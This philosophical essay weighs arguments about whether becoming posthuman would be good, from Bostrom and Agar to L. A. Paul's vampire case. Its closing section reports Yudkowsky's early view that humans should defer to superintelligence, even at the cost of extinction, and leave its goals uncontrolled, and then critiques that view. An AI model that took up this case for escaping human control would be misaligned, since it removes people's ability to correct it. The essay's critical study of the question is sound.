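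If that is right, step 2 is too strong as it stands, and the dispute is then about our evidence for how we would respond to posthuman goods if we knew them. The reader of novels has nine earlier books as evidence, and Bostrom acknowledges that ours is much weaker. The people now best placed to judge are not perfectly rational, informed or acquainted with posthuman life, and he allows that they might change their minds if they were.

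In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, the philosopher Andrés Vaccari (2019) argues that Bostrom asks us to accept an unknown as a reason, and that "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason". He accepts that we can choose something without being able to imagine it. Someone who has never been kite-surfing can decide to try it because it is safe, she likes flying and she enjoys taking risks. But Vaccari thinks we can't describe posthuman life even in this general way, so posthumanity is unintelligible and should carry no moral weight. He concludes that opponents of enhancement can't appeal to a dreadful posthuman future either.

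An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes the world after a technological singularity in similar terms, as "a perfect blank" into which we can project the best and the worst of things. But we know that Ruth's life is long, that she has friends and that she enjoys it. People decide to go kite-surfing because of facts like these. Vaccari's slogan is true of a good we know nothing about, but the reader waiting for a tenth novel isn't relying on such a good, and neither is Bostrom in his more careful moments.

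Vaccari is more convincing when he asks what anyone should do with the theory. Telling parents that they ought to explore undiscovered values doesn't help them choose which enhancements to give their child. Gills, wings and eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum would each open up new experiences, and Bostrom's account gives us no way to decide which are worth having. Vaccari also takes an example from Agar, who imagines posthumans with such a refined sense of smell that they enjoy the scent of dog excrement. These posthumans would know the smell far better than we do, but hardly anyone would say that their pleasure in it is among our values now, or that we should alter children so that they can have it.

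Vaccari also objects to the step from having a capacity to having a good life. He borrows an example from Buchanan and his co-authors, in which Cynthia, a very empathetic woman, uses her gift to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retirees. Bostrom claims only that a capacity normally makes a life better, as money does, even though a rich man may be killed for his money. He also assumes that posthumans would live in a society suited to them. Bostrom is asking what is good for the person who has the capacity, and Cynthia might do well out of her empathy. Her victims matter more when the question is whether to welcome a whole posthuman world. That world would result from countless decisions by people with different values, and Vaccari is right that nobody can say what they would be agreeing to by welcoming it.

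### Samples of something better

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom looks for evidence in the reader's own past. The narrator asks her to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps when she was in love or talking on a terrace one night. She may have thought then that she hadn't realised life could be like this. An hour later, ordinary life had begun to settle over the memory like soot.

Such a moment gives the reader a sample of something good and evidence that they used to underestimate how good life could be. Someone who has been pleasantly surprised several times has some reason to think it could happen again. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who admires the letter, has developed this into a way of thinking about utopia. He thinks concrete utopias, in which people live much as we do but without the problems, are far too small. He likes Bostrom's comparison with great apes who ask whether to evolve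 into humans and list unlimited bananas as an advantage. The apes would get their bananas, but their list leaves out almost everything that matters about being human.

Carlsmith calls a utopia sublime when its description stresses how far it lies beyond us. He recognises that making such a utopia incomprehensible tends to remove anything a person could care about from the description. He therefore starts from the best moments people have had and imagines going much further in the same direction. Nothing in physics suggests that human brains have reached the limit of how far this can go. He expects the result to be very strange, but thinks that if we fully understood it, we would recognise in it what we had been seeking all along.

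Bostrom also says how he might be wrong. People may be unable to value things so much deeper and more intense than what they have now. The space of possible experience would then be as large as he thinks, but our values would not extend to all of it. Bostrom needs to show that they do, and facts about neurons can show only that richer minds are possible, not that we would want to want what those minds have.

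The letter's narrator says that the reader's best moment is no closer to what he has than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. You can learn something about a bottle of wine from a sip, but not from the word "wine". He adds that what he has "is not more of what you have". If so, the reader's own happiness is a poor guide to his, and she can't work out what his is like by imagining her best moments continuing and growing stronger.

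Many of the best moments in life are also about something. A father's joy at his daughter's birth is joy about her, and he would be offended if someone offered him the same feeling without her. Other moments, such as a cocaine high, seem wonderful but turn out badly. The narrator knows this and warns that fools will build fools' paradises. He advises the reader to go easy on engineering happiness until she has the wisdom to do it properly.

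Bostrom also uses an analogy that doesn't depend on samples. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports that plains, forests and rivers stretch to the horizon. The tribe could reasonably suppose that so much land contains something of great value. Likewise, the range of possible posthuman lives is so much larger than the range of human ones that it would be surprising if all the best lives were human.

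This makes it plausible that some posthuman lives would be better than any human life, which is all Bostrom claims. But the larger range very likely contains the worst lives as well. The villagers also have advantages that we lack in judging posthuman lives, since they already know what a river is good for, and one of them can walk over the ridge, look around and return.

### Better as the enemy of good

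The philosopher Michael Hauskeller worries about what such hopes do to people who hold them. In *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* (2011), he defends Michael Sandel's view that trying to make better people encourages an attitude of mastery and weakens our appreciation of life as a gift. John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains how Hauskeller turns a related argument against Bostrom. Berkeley's angel would loathe the brightest throne on earth, and Bostrom's posthuman, at 170, listens to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Hauskeller takes this to imply that Mozart is good only until something better comes along. People who think this way about everything would lose sight of the value their present lives have in themselves.

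The remark about Mozart doesn't strictly imply this, because finding something better doesn't make what we already have any worse. Bostrom says that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs, and a lover of Cézanne can still enjoy a sunrise. However, Bostrom's letter supports Hauskeller better. Its narrator calls commuters sleepwalkers, describes great works of culture as the achievement of homunculi, and says that a single drop of his happiness would justify a human life. A reader who believed him might well feel cheated after an ordinary pleasant day.

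Danaher agrees that we should appreciate the non-relative value of our lives, but doubts that enhancement would necessarily prevent us from doing so. In the IEET essay, he suggests that posthumans might exchange one set of intrinsic goods for another, which could be worth doing if the new set were better. He finds it more plausible that the attitude behind enhancement would leave people permanently dissatisfied, wanting to escape each new condition they reached.

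Hauskeller's argument bears on what we would lose in the transition, because people who have learned to see the present as soot will underestimate that loss. It doesn't show that a posthuman life would be bad. But people can want a better future without contempt for the present, just as a woman can want a cure for her mother's arthritis without thinking less of the afternoons they already spend together.

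In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in what his subtitle calls "a solved world", where technology has gone as well as it possibly could. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that he regards most earlier utopias as shallow because they still have problems and only handle them better. For example, people still fall ill, but they get good free health care.

The question complicates his earlier picture. Ruth helps friends in difficulty and works to reduce animal suffering, and these are among the parts of her life we can most easily admire. In a solved world, her friends would have no serious difficulties and the animals would not need her. She would still have the game, but that is the part we understand least. In the earlier essay, Bostrom answered the worry that posthumans would run out of challenges by saying they could take on harder ones. That reply works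 only while something difficult still needs doing. If nothing does, posthumans would have to invent difficulties or find that they could live well without any, and we have much less experience of either to judge by.

### Who would be approving

Lewis noted that his definition leaves several questions open, including which conditions count as ideal and who "we" are. These two are fairly easy to answer for the Mass in B minor, since the man who loves music only has to go to a concert. The concert won't make him a different person, and if he likes the Mass, his existing taste explains why. The questions are harder for posthuman music, because he may need a different brain to become fully acquainted with it.

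This matters because Lewis's theory is about dispositions we have now. A dry log is flammable even if nobody ever lights it. But if you had to soak it in petrol before it would burn, you would learn more about the petrol than about the log. Similarly, if engineers gave a man new faculties and he then loved posthuman music, he might have discovered a value he already had, or the engineers might have given him a new one, and the two would probably feel the same to him.

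Suppose 200 people each undergo a different change, which is good for 100 of them and bad for the other 100. If 95 of those who benefit approve afterwards, and only 20 of those who are harmed do, then 95 of the 115 approvals are correct, or about 83 per cent. But if the changes themselves make people approve, there may be 95 approvals in each group. Then only half are correct, which is what we would have guessed without asking anyone. On Lewis's theory, approval under ideal conditions could not be mistaken in this way, because it is what makes something a value. But real posthumans would never be in such conditions, so their approval could only be evidence of value.

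A defender of Bostrom could try to rule out changes that create approval by saying that a new faculty counts as acquaintance only if it lets a person perceive something without also making her like it. This works well enough for sight but less well for new emotions, because having an emotion already means caring about something in a certain way. For example, a person could not acquire romantic love and be completely indifferent to the people she loved.

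It also matters whether the person who approves is still the person who had to choose. Bostrom discusses an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who might agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It wouldn't follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He would lose his memories, goals and personality, and there might be nobody left to enjoy the improvement. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman could be different. The case for survival is strongest, he says, if all of these conditions hold:

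- the change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones
- it happens gradually
- the person freely and competently chooses each step
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires
- she keeps many of her relationships
- the change fits the story she tells about her life

Ruth satisfies most of these conditions, though she may not satisfy the one about relationships. Bostrom doesn't require all of them. He points out that adults have changed enormously since infancy, and that we don't think it bad for a child to grow up. A standard of identity strict enough to make a posthuman someone else would probably also make an adult a different person from the infant they once were.

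Growing up is a powerful comparison, but children have no equally good alternative to it. A child who never matured would miss most of what human life offers and would depend on others to survive, whereas a healthy adult who stays human has a life she already understands and may love. And although a grown woman is glad that she no longer plays with dolls all day, we don't think a girl of six has a reason to stop. The woman's preferences are evidence of what will be good for the girl as an adult, and only indirectly of what is good for her at six.

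Philosophers who define a person's good by what she would want with full information sometimes ask instead what the informed person would want for her uninformed self, rather than for herself. We would then ask whether Ruth at 170, remembering what it was like to be an ordinary woman, would advise that woman to begin. This is a better question, but on another path Ruth might have become part of a merged mind that was equally pleased with how things had gone and gave the opposite advice about which changes to make. Each adviser would know only her own kind of life from the inside. An adviser fully acquainted with both would have to be a third kind of being, and it is not obvious why Ruth today should defer to that one either.

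The approval of a future self therefore can't settle the question alone, but it can still matter, since most people's values include some willingness to let their values grow. A person who thinks she would come to love posthuman music has a reason to find out more about it and to keep open the chance of hearing it. She still has to weigh that reason against everything else she cares about. Lewis's theory doesn't imply that a value she would discover later outweighs one she has now.

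Bostrom accepts this in the case of Mr Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against one of her central wishes. If Mrs Bloggs doesn't want him to become posthuman, doing so could be bad for him overall, however much he would understand and enjoy. Bostrom treats this as a special case, because people could keep most of their commitments after the change and might even keep them better. That is surely true of a promise to repay a loan or finish a book, but a couple who have promised to grow old together would have to release each other from that promise before becoming posthuman.

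## Agar's refusal and the problem of choosing to become someone else

Bostrom thinks Mr Bloggs, who might stay human for his wife's sake, is a special case, but Nicholas Agar thinks most people have similar reasons to stay human. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that much of what makes our lives worth living is our attachment to particular people, projects and pastimes, and that radical enhancement would weaken or end these attachments. By radical enhancement he means raising human abilities far beyond what is now possible. He accepts moderate enhancement, such as a genetic change that would make someone about as fast as today's best sprinters.

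Agar bases his refusal on what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), John Danaher sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Humans should do what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what doesn't.
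2. What members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living have no value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue it.

In the fourth step, Agar claims only that this may happen, but in the fifth he rules out radical enhancement altogether. He justifies this with the precautionary principle, and asks defenders of radical enhancement to show that the bad outcome won't occur. Danaher replies that Agar still has to say how bad an outcome must be, and how strong the evidence for it, before the principle applies. This bad outcome is also unusual because the posthumans might be delighted with it.

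Agar can accept that they would be right to be delighted. *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016) explains that Agar separates universal values, which hold whoever is judging, from local values, which depend on the judge. The elimination of terrible diseases is a universal value. A mother's preference for her own son over the cleverer boy next door is a local one. She doesn't think the other boy matters less, and she would expect his mother to prefer him. Agar thinks humans may prefer humanity in the same way, even if posthumans are objectively superior.

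Agar's most vivid example comes from *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with "pod people" who have no emotions and want above all to convert everyone else. According to Davies in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar thinks it isn't objectively bad to be a pod person, since pod people are satisfied with their lives. But he thinks it would still be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would have reason to be glad afterwards. We understand pod people quite well, so the mistake has nothing to do with incomprehensibility.

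### What enhancement might take away

Agar expects radical enhancement to alienate people from their own commitments, from their children and from the human achievements they admire. He illustrates the first with Johnny, a ten-year-old who loves model aeroplanes, video games and a girl called Mandy. By forty, Johnny will probably have lost interest in all three. Agar thinks an adult whose intelligence grew as much again would leave her present concerns behind in the same way. If she now campaigns against pollution, she might still think it bad but turn her attention to galaxy-scale problems.

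The philosopher Mark Walker asked Agar whether, if present values matter so much, a ten-year-old should take a "Peter Pan pill" and never grow up. Agar says no, because children learn early that childhood is a stage. They can see that their parents don't share their obsession with Thomas the Tank Engine. Adults don't regard adulthood as a stage. Agar worries that people who kept enhancing themselves would live in a permanent second childhood, never settled enough to form mature commitments.

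Agar's reply depends on how adults happen to see their lives. Many transhumanists already think of ordinary adulthood as a stage, and a child who grew up among posthumans probably would too. His reply gives the rest of us a reason to refuse, but that reason might not last if attitudes changed.

Agar's second worry is about families. Poor parents don't hand their children over to film stars, even though the children would have more money and better schools. They want to understand their children's achievements and share their lives, which would be difficult with a child many times more intelligent than they are. Falao replies that parents willing to enhance their children would probably want to be enhanced too.

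The third worry is that posthuman feats would not interest human spectators. A car can cover 1,500 metres faster than the best runner, but people pay to watch the runner. Agar thinks this is because we can imagine ourselves in a human athlete's place and learn something about what beings like us can do, which we couldn't do with posthumans. Falao objects that many people enjoy dog racing without identifying with the dogs.

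Agar may be too confident about how people would change. He predicts that if both members of a couple became far more intelligent, their interests would probably pull them apart. Davies finds no good reason to expect this. A music lover might give up Bach for something we can't imagine, but she would probably still love music, and so might her husband. But it is just as hard to be sure they would stay together. Jamie Bronstein, reviewing *Humanity's End* in 2010, shares Agar's doubts about whether posthumans would still enjoy what we enjoy. She notes that we are closely related to chimpanzees, yet few of us much enjoy picking lice out of one another's hair.

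### Whether the species matters

Falao thinks Agar's species-relativist argument is circular. As Falao reconstructs it, Agar starts from the fact that we are human and concludes that we should remain human, without showing what makes human experiences better than posthuman ones. A posthuman could use the same reasoning to defend being posthuman. Our ancestors lost a way of life when they evolved into modern humans, and hardly anyone regrets it.

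I think the charge of circularity is too strong. A mother who prefers her own son isn't arguing in a circle, and she needn't show that he is better than other children. Agar can also agree that posthumans would have equally good reasons to stay as they were, because his view is relativist. But Falao is right to ask why the boundary between species should matter so much. The mother loves her son because he is hers, but it isn't obvious that being human is why anyone loves her friends or her garden.

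Agar defines a species biologically, as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that radical enhancement would always prevent breeding with ordinary humans, and points out that Agar's main worries would apply even if it didn't. People who lived for centuries might become terrified of accidents or lose interest in those they once loved, even if they still had children with ordinary humans. Blackford also doubts that humans share enough values to support Agar's argument. Nearly all humans care about their children and their own safety, but they disagree about much else, and many dislike being mortal.

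Davies suggests a better version. A young radical may dread growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father, and she has reason to resist it even though she would still be entirely human. But a man who has always hated having emotions might not lose much if the pod people took him. On this view, someone's reason to resist changing depends on how much the values at stake matter to them. Someone who loves her husband wants his companionship, and wouldn't leave him for a stranger who offered more of it.

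This makes the argument easier to defend, but it doesn't show that everyone must refuse radical enhancement. Davies accepts that some people care less about their relationships, or don't much like who they are, and might reasonably think the change worth what they would lose. A woman may still decline a change that would end her love for the people closest to her, without having to prove that posthuman lives are worse than hers.

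### What could be good for her

Even this permission needs some link between a person's good and the person she already is. Otherwise a posthuman life could be best for her whatever she cared about now. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton held that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling if rational and aware. He thought any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

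This is different from saying that people should follow their present tastes. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his condition, he would want his uninformed self to drink clear liquids instead. So clear liquids are good for him, although they don't appeal to him at all.

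Lonnie can also find this out for himself. If he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may start to want it. Zhuang (2025) calls this feature of Railton's account "feedback", meaning that facts about our good can affect what we think and do. Feedback helps Lonnie because he wants to feel well both before and after his drink. Becoming a pod person would also produce feedback, but the being who received it would no longer want what the person had wanted before the change.

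Railton's constraint doesn't settle the dispute in Agar's favour. Someone fully aware of posthuman life might find it compelling, as Bostrom hopes when he appeals to Lewis's dispositional theory of value. But full awareness can also reveal that people don't value what they thought they did. Agar imagines a man who loves the few minutes of Wagner's *Ring* that he heard in *Apocalypse Now*. If hearing all fifteen hours would put him off, he doesn't really value the *Ring*. Posthuman life might disappoint its admirers in the same way.

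The constraint does count against people who would have us serve a purpose unconnected to anything we want. Blackford discusses Ted Chu, who argues in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) that humanity should create "cosmic beings" to continue the evolution of the universe. Chu treats human happiness as worthwhile only if it serves that end. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt this goal if it serves none of their existing values, and finds no convincing answer. A follower of Chu could reply that the cosmic beings would be good without qualification. Railton's constraint can't refute this, because it concerns only what is good for a particular person. It does mean that nobody should present the plan to us as being for our benefit.

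### The vampire's offer

Suppose a woman accepts all this and tries to decide whether becoming posthuman would be good for her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual way of deciding fails in such cases. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for Edge, Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. You would gain immortality, speed, strength and new senses, but you would be undead and have to drink blood. Modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, so you would not have to murder anyone.

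Paul (2019) points out that you can learn all of these facts beforehand and still not know what it would be like to be a vampire. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the first with durian, a strong-smelling fruit. When you first taste it, you learn what it is like and how much you value it. The second kind changes your main preferences and priorities, as becoming a parent often does, and a transformative choice involves both kinds.

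In the earlier gambles on a posthuman future, the value V was unknown because nobody knew what the future would contain. In the vampire case, you might know exactly what your life would contain and still be unable to assign V for an expected-value calculation, because the value of that life depends on an experience you haven't had.

The change in your preferences makes this worse. Suppose that by your present values a human life scores 60 and a vampire's life 20, while by a vampire's values they score 10 and 90. You should stay human if you use your present values and convert if you use the vampire's. Adding the scores gives 70 for the human life and 110 for the vampire's, which favors converting. But by the same method you should also take any drug that would make you fanatically pleased to have taken it, or become a pod person, since pod people value conversion above everything else.

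The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Transformative Experience" traces part of this problem to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued in 2006 that rationality doesn't govern big decisions because they tend to transform the person who makes them. Paul is more hopeful. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of her book *Transformative Experience*, she thinks you can choose rationally if you value discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad. You then compare finding out with not finding out, rather than a human life with a vampire's, and you can say now how much each of those options matters to you.

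This works best when the discovery matters a great deal and a bad result would be bearable. Many people would like to know what it is to be a parent, even if it proved harder than they hoped. Far fewer would become vampires out of curiosity if they might be miserable forever. A person may risk her own life to discover something, but it is harder to justify imposing that risk on other people, which is a difficulty for Roden's proposal to learn about posthumans by creating them.

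You can sometimes avoid Paul's problem by choosing for a reason that doesn't depend on what the new life is like. A dying woman might accept the vampire's offer because she wants to see her children grow up. She doesn't need to know what being a vampire is like, but she does need to know that she will still care about her children. Agar's worry about attachment therefore matters most for people who seem to have the best reasons to accept.

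### Asking people who have changed

In Paul's story, all your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you that it is fabulous and that you should do it too. It would be foolish to ignore them, but it is unclear what you have learned, because they are judging with a vampire's preferences. You also can't learn from their testimony what it will be like to be you afterwards, a point the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes about parenthood.

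Bostrom's examples of paraplegics and elderly hospital patients suggest that testimony can correct an outsider's view of a life. In both cases, outsiders thought less of the life than the people living it did. Someone who dreads becoming posthuman may be making the same mistake, and should take a posthuman's cheerful report seriously.

But people who become paraplegic keep their language, their memories and most of what they care about. Their doctors can talk with them, see that they are enjoying life and meet their families. If posthumans told us they were happy, we might not be able to tell whether they meant anything like what we mean by the word.

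Treatments that act on the brain come closer to the vampire's offer. Doctors use deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, for disorders such as Parkinson's disease. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) describes research in which some patients' symptoms improved but they also acquired new dispositions. These could make patients feel unlike themselves and wonder whether a new trait came from them or from the device. Friends and relatives sometimes noticed the change.

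Such patients are useful witnesses because they still judge the change partly by how they used to be. Brennan points out that people who chose enhancement would be better prepared to accept a changed personality, since they would have wanted their minds to change. That may be true, but being prepared would also make them less likely to report a loss.

Testimony from people who had become posthuman and then changed back would help, but no one has done this, and no one ever will if the change is irreversible.

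The evidence on adaptation is even weaker against Agar, because he doesn't predict that enhanced people will be unhappy. Pod people would rate their quality of life highly in a survey. If a woman fears that she will stop loving her husband, it doesn't comfort her to hear that she won't mind once it happens.

### Choosing by present values

Blackford thinks we can only choose by the values we have now, because our later values depend on what we choose, and he doubts that any values have authority over us regardless of what we want. He adds that our present values already include some openness to change, so his argument supports Agar less than it first appears to. People start careers, join armies and have children knowing that they will come to care about different things as a result. Few of them have a separate wish that their values should never change.

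The same is true of societies. Blackford suggests that if our ancestors had predicted the future better, they might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the loss of many sexual taboos. Citizens of liberal democracies often value openness to new ideas without knowing where it will lead.

Openness to change has limits, however. A father may be happy for his taste in music and even his politics to change, but not for his love of his daughter to fade. Turning down an enhancement for that reason doesn't make him closed-minded about change in general. Agar could accept everything Blackford says about openness and still refuse the particular changes he fears.

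Blackford also thinks radical enhancement differs from the familiar cases. Someone who wants to become a doctor can watch doctors at work and ask them about it. Blackford borrows Callard's terms to call this aspiration, and contrasts it with the adventure of a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" without much idea of what she will find. The first people to enhance themselves radically would be on an adventure. He calls their future doubly unknown, because the experience would transform them and nobody has been through it yet. He thinks this is a reason to hesitate, and that we should try to limit how bad the worst result could be by our present standards.

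Sometimes people's present projects may require the change. Agar (2025) partly retracts his earlier view in *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*, accepting that radical enhancement may be essential for humans who settle in space, although it may still be imprudent and immoral for those who stay on Earth. If so, species membership no longer determines whether someone should refuse enhancement. One sister might have good reason to accept a change because she had decided to live on Mars, while another with the same upbringing had good reason to refuse it.

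### One step at a time

Agar objects mainly to sudden change. At the end of *Humanity's End*, he concedes that humans might become radically enhanced together over many generations, as the biologist Julian Huxley hoped, without losing touch with their children or their former selves. Brennan develops this idea into a plan in which each generation would make a moderate enhancement, live with it until it seemed normal, and then decide whether to make another. After enough steps, people would have abilities that seemed radical to us but only slightly better than normal to them.

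Brennan adds several restrictions. Each change must be moderate relative to a person's abilities at about age two. Later generations would therefore receive some of their enhancements before birth or in infancy, when they have few values to lose and will remember nothing of what came before. Each generation would decide democratically whether to continue, while scientists watched for unexpected effects. If the only possible next step were radical, society would have to stop. Brennan admits that transhumanists may be disappointed, since people now alive are unlikely to benefit. The woman with cancer, who wanted to live long enough to enjoy the posthuman future, would gain nothing from this plan.

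The programme addresses several of the difficulties described above. Parents would remain similar enough to their children to understand them. People considering a step could picture most of its results, and if a few volunteers went first, others could ask them about the rest. Brennan also considers people who refuse every enhancement, as the Amish refuse much modern technology. If some of their descendants later wanted to catch up, they would need a radical enhancement. Brennan would permit this case by case, with safeguards like those for voluntary euthanasia, because the person who asked for it might not survive it in the sense that matters.

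But a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody at the start would have accepted. Suppose each generation would refuse any change that cost it more than a fifth of what it cares about, and each step costs only a tenth. Every generation says yes. The share of the first generation's concerns that survives is then

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 after ten steps, and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 after twenty.

The first generation would have turned down the world of the twentieth if anyone had offered it to them in one piece.

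Brennan concedes much of this. Enhanced people might eventually care about us no more than we care about *Homo erectus*. Brennan thinks our interest in *Homo erectus* would be mainly anthropological even if it had been alive 500 years ago. Brennan treats the loss as something progress requires, and says that people could stop enhancing themselves if there were evidence that humanity was worse off. But people would judge that evidence by the values of their own generation. If the changes had gradually made them indifferent to friendship, they would not see its disappearance as a reason to stop.

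Something similar already happens without enhancement. Hopster's *Future value change* (2022) describes how technology and history change what people consider good or bad. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries since the 1960s, and illegitimate birth, once a disgrace in England, now has almost none. People now care about sustainability, which hardly anyone clearly described as a value before the late twentieth century. Privacy used to be mainly about physical space and is now largely about information. Hopster thinks moral values often develop in response to the problems of living together, so new problems will probably produce new values.

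An Englishwoman of 1500 might have been horrified by much of this, but few people think her horror would have justified preventing it. A defender of small steps can ask why our horror at the twentieth generation should count for more.

The answer may depend on how much survives every change. Danaher suggested that any plausible list of goods will draw on a fairly fixed stock, including pleasure, knowledge, friendship and family. If Danaher is right, the losses in the calculation would eventually level off, and we would recognise much in the lives of our remote descendants. Hopster disagrees and thinks history is more open-ended. Even so, the Englishwoman would find people today falling in love, fearing death and grieving for their parents, perhaps because human bodies and emotions have changed so little since her time. Enhancement could change those too, so past changes in values may be a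 poor guide to the size of future ones.

One precaution would be to compare each step with the starting point as well as with the step before. The abstainers, whom Brennan treats mainly as a problem, might be best placed to do this. They would still hold something close to the original values and could say when the others had given up too much. But after enough steps they might no longer understand the people they were judging, and the enhanced might see no more reason to listen to them than an adult would see to let a ten-year-old choose her career.

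## Trusting greater minds to judge: Yudkowsky in 1998 and today's advocates of AI successors

Parents overrule a ten-year-old about school and bedtime because they can judge her interests better than she can. If greater minds understood us as well as parents understand children, it might be sensible to accept their view of what is good even when we couldn't follow it. To defer in this way is to accept that something is good because a better-placed judge says so, without seeing why. Nobody thinks the woman with cancer is unreasonable when she defers to her oncologist and takes a drug without being able to explain how it works.

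Deference may offer a way around step 2 of the argument. The patient can give a reason for thinking the drug is good for her without understanding what makes it good. This is a thin kind of valuing, like Callard's belief that the opera she doesn't love is valuable, but it may be enough for someone to welcome a future.

### The argument of 1998

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now best known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone. But at eighteen, in his contribution to Hanson's 1998 collection on the Singularity, he wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". He expected our bodies and our civilisation to disappear, though people might survive in some form. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

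He still thought the Singularity was a good thing. He admitted that he couldn't work out what the ultimate good was, but superintelligences would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by it and better equipped to bring it about. Anyone who wanted the ultimate good should therefore want superintelligence, even without knowing what it would do. The reasoning needs four assumptions:

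- Moral questions have true answers that don't depend on who is asking.
- More intelligent minds are better at finding those answers.
- A mind that finds them will want to act on them.
- We should want the true good even if it costs us everything else we care about.

Each of these claims could be false even if the ones before it were true. A brilliant mind that had never felt pain might be a poor judge of how bad pain is. A con man may know that it is wrong to rob pensioners and do it anyway. And a mother may accept that her savings would do more good elsewhere and still spend them on her son.

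Yudkowsky acknowledged that the first assumption might be false. Morality might be arbitrary, differ between observers and come from evolution instead of logic. In that case, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong", although immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He went ahead because he thought the truth usually turns out to be objective and different from what people would prefer, and because he put rational goals, even hypothetical ones, ahead of arbitrary ones.

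He also argued that if the superintelligences exterminated you, they would have reasons so compelling that you would agree with them if someone raised you to their level. He thought any sound objection to their plans would occur to them too. No event could have proved this argument wrong, because it implied that whatever the superintelligences did was wise, even if everyone died.

This deference is strange because Yudkowsky was approving in advance of whatever a superintelligence would decide, and in 1998 none existed. The oncologist, by contrast, has already examined her patient and named a drug. Yudkowsky also advised programmers not to choose an AI's goals or control it by anything except truthful logic, because he thought imposed goals would go wrong in unforeseen ways. If his assumptions were false, following this advice would have removed the most obvious reason for the new minds to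 care about people.

### Why "nothing to lose" was a mistake

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs a similar argument he had made in 1997 in order to refute it. The younger Yudkowsky supposed that life either has a meaning or doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect an expected-value calculation. If it does, humans need a superintelligence to find the meaning, because they have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy. He concluded that building one might turn out to be right and could not turn out to be wrong.

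With invented numbers, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would find and obey them, which would improve the world by 50. If nothing matters in the remaining cases, the expected gain from building it is

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that no moral truth binds every mind, but that things still matter a great deal to us. A superintelligence might then have no interest in anything we care about and destroy it. If we count that as a loss of 100, the result is

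0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−100) = −10.

Building it is now a bad bet, even though the optimistic view of morality is more likely than not to be true.

Yudkowsky traces the mistake to assuming, without noticing, that what people mean by "right" is a logic able to compel any mind. He had also treated his ignorance as something he could plan around. He writes that an unexplored spot on a map may hide a land mine, and that a good excuse for not knowing about it won't protect anyone who steps there. He advises readers to be wary whenever someone admits ignorance and then says "but".

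Moral truths may still exist, and someone who believes in them can hope that greater minds will find them. But that person also needs evidence that intelligence makes minds act well, and the human evidence is mixed, since intelligent people have served both good and terrible causes.

### When deference is reasonable

The patient has three reasons to trust her oncologist that are better than the doctor's intelligence. The oncologist has a track record of treating people with the same illness. She shares the patient's aim, which is to get well. The patient can also check on her by asking for a second opinion, looking at the next scan or stopping the drug. Trust is sometimes reasonable when one of these is missing. A climber with a broken leg can reasonably obey the first doctor who comes along, though he knows nothing of her record. But it would be reckless to trust someone when all three are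 missing.

Greater intelligence can't replace a shared aim. Suppose you would find the best option yourself 70 per cent of the time. An adviser who shares your aims recommends it 99 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't recommends it only 10 per cent of the time, by accident. If q is the probability that your adviser shares your aims, deferring does better than deciding for yourself only when

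0.99q + 0.10(1 − q) > 0.70, so q must be greater than about 0.674.

If an adviser who shared your aims never made a mistake, q would still have to be greater than about 0.667, so making the adviser cleverer hardly changes how sure you need to be that it shares your aims.

A track record is also harder to establish for judgments of value than for medicine. Doctors can check whether a tumour has shrunk, but nobody has a list of correct answers to check moral verdicts against. The nearest equivalent would be a record of surprising claims about what is good that we rejected at first and accepted after long thought. Early opponents of slavery now have such a record. If a greater mind had made a hundred claims that we came to accept in this way, we could reasonably give some weight to its next verdict before we understood it. But a very persuasive mind could win us over that often even if it were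 always wrong. The record would be better evidence if some people had reached the same conclusions independently.

### Deferring to our own better judgment

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he no longer remembers the order of events. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says he made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen, which led him to think he could build a powerful self-improving mind and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty.

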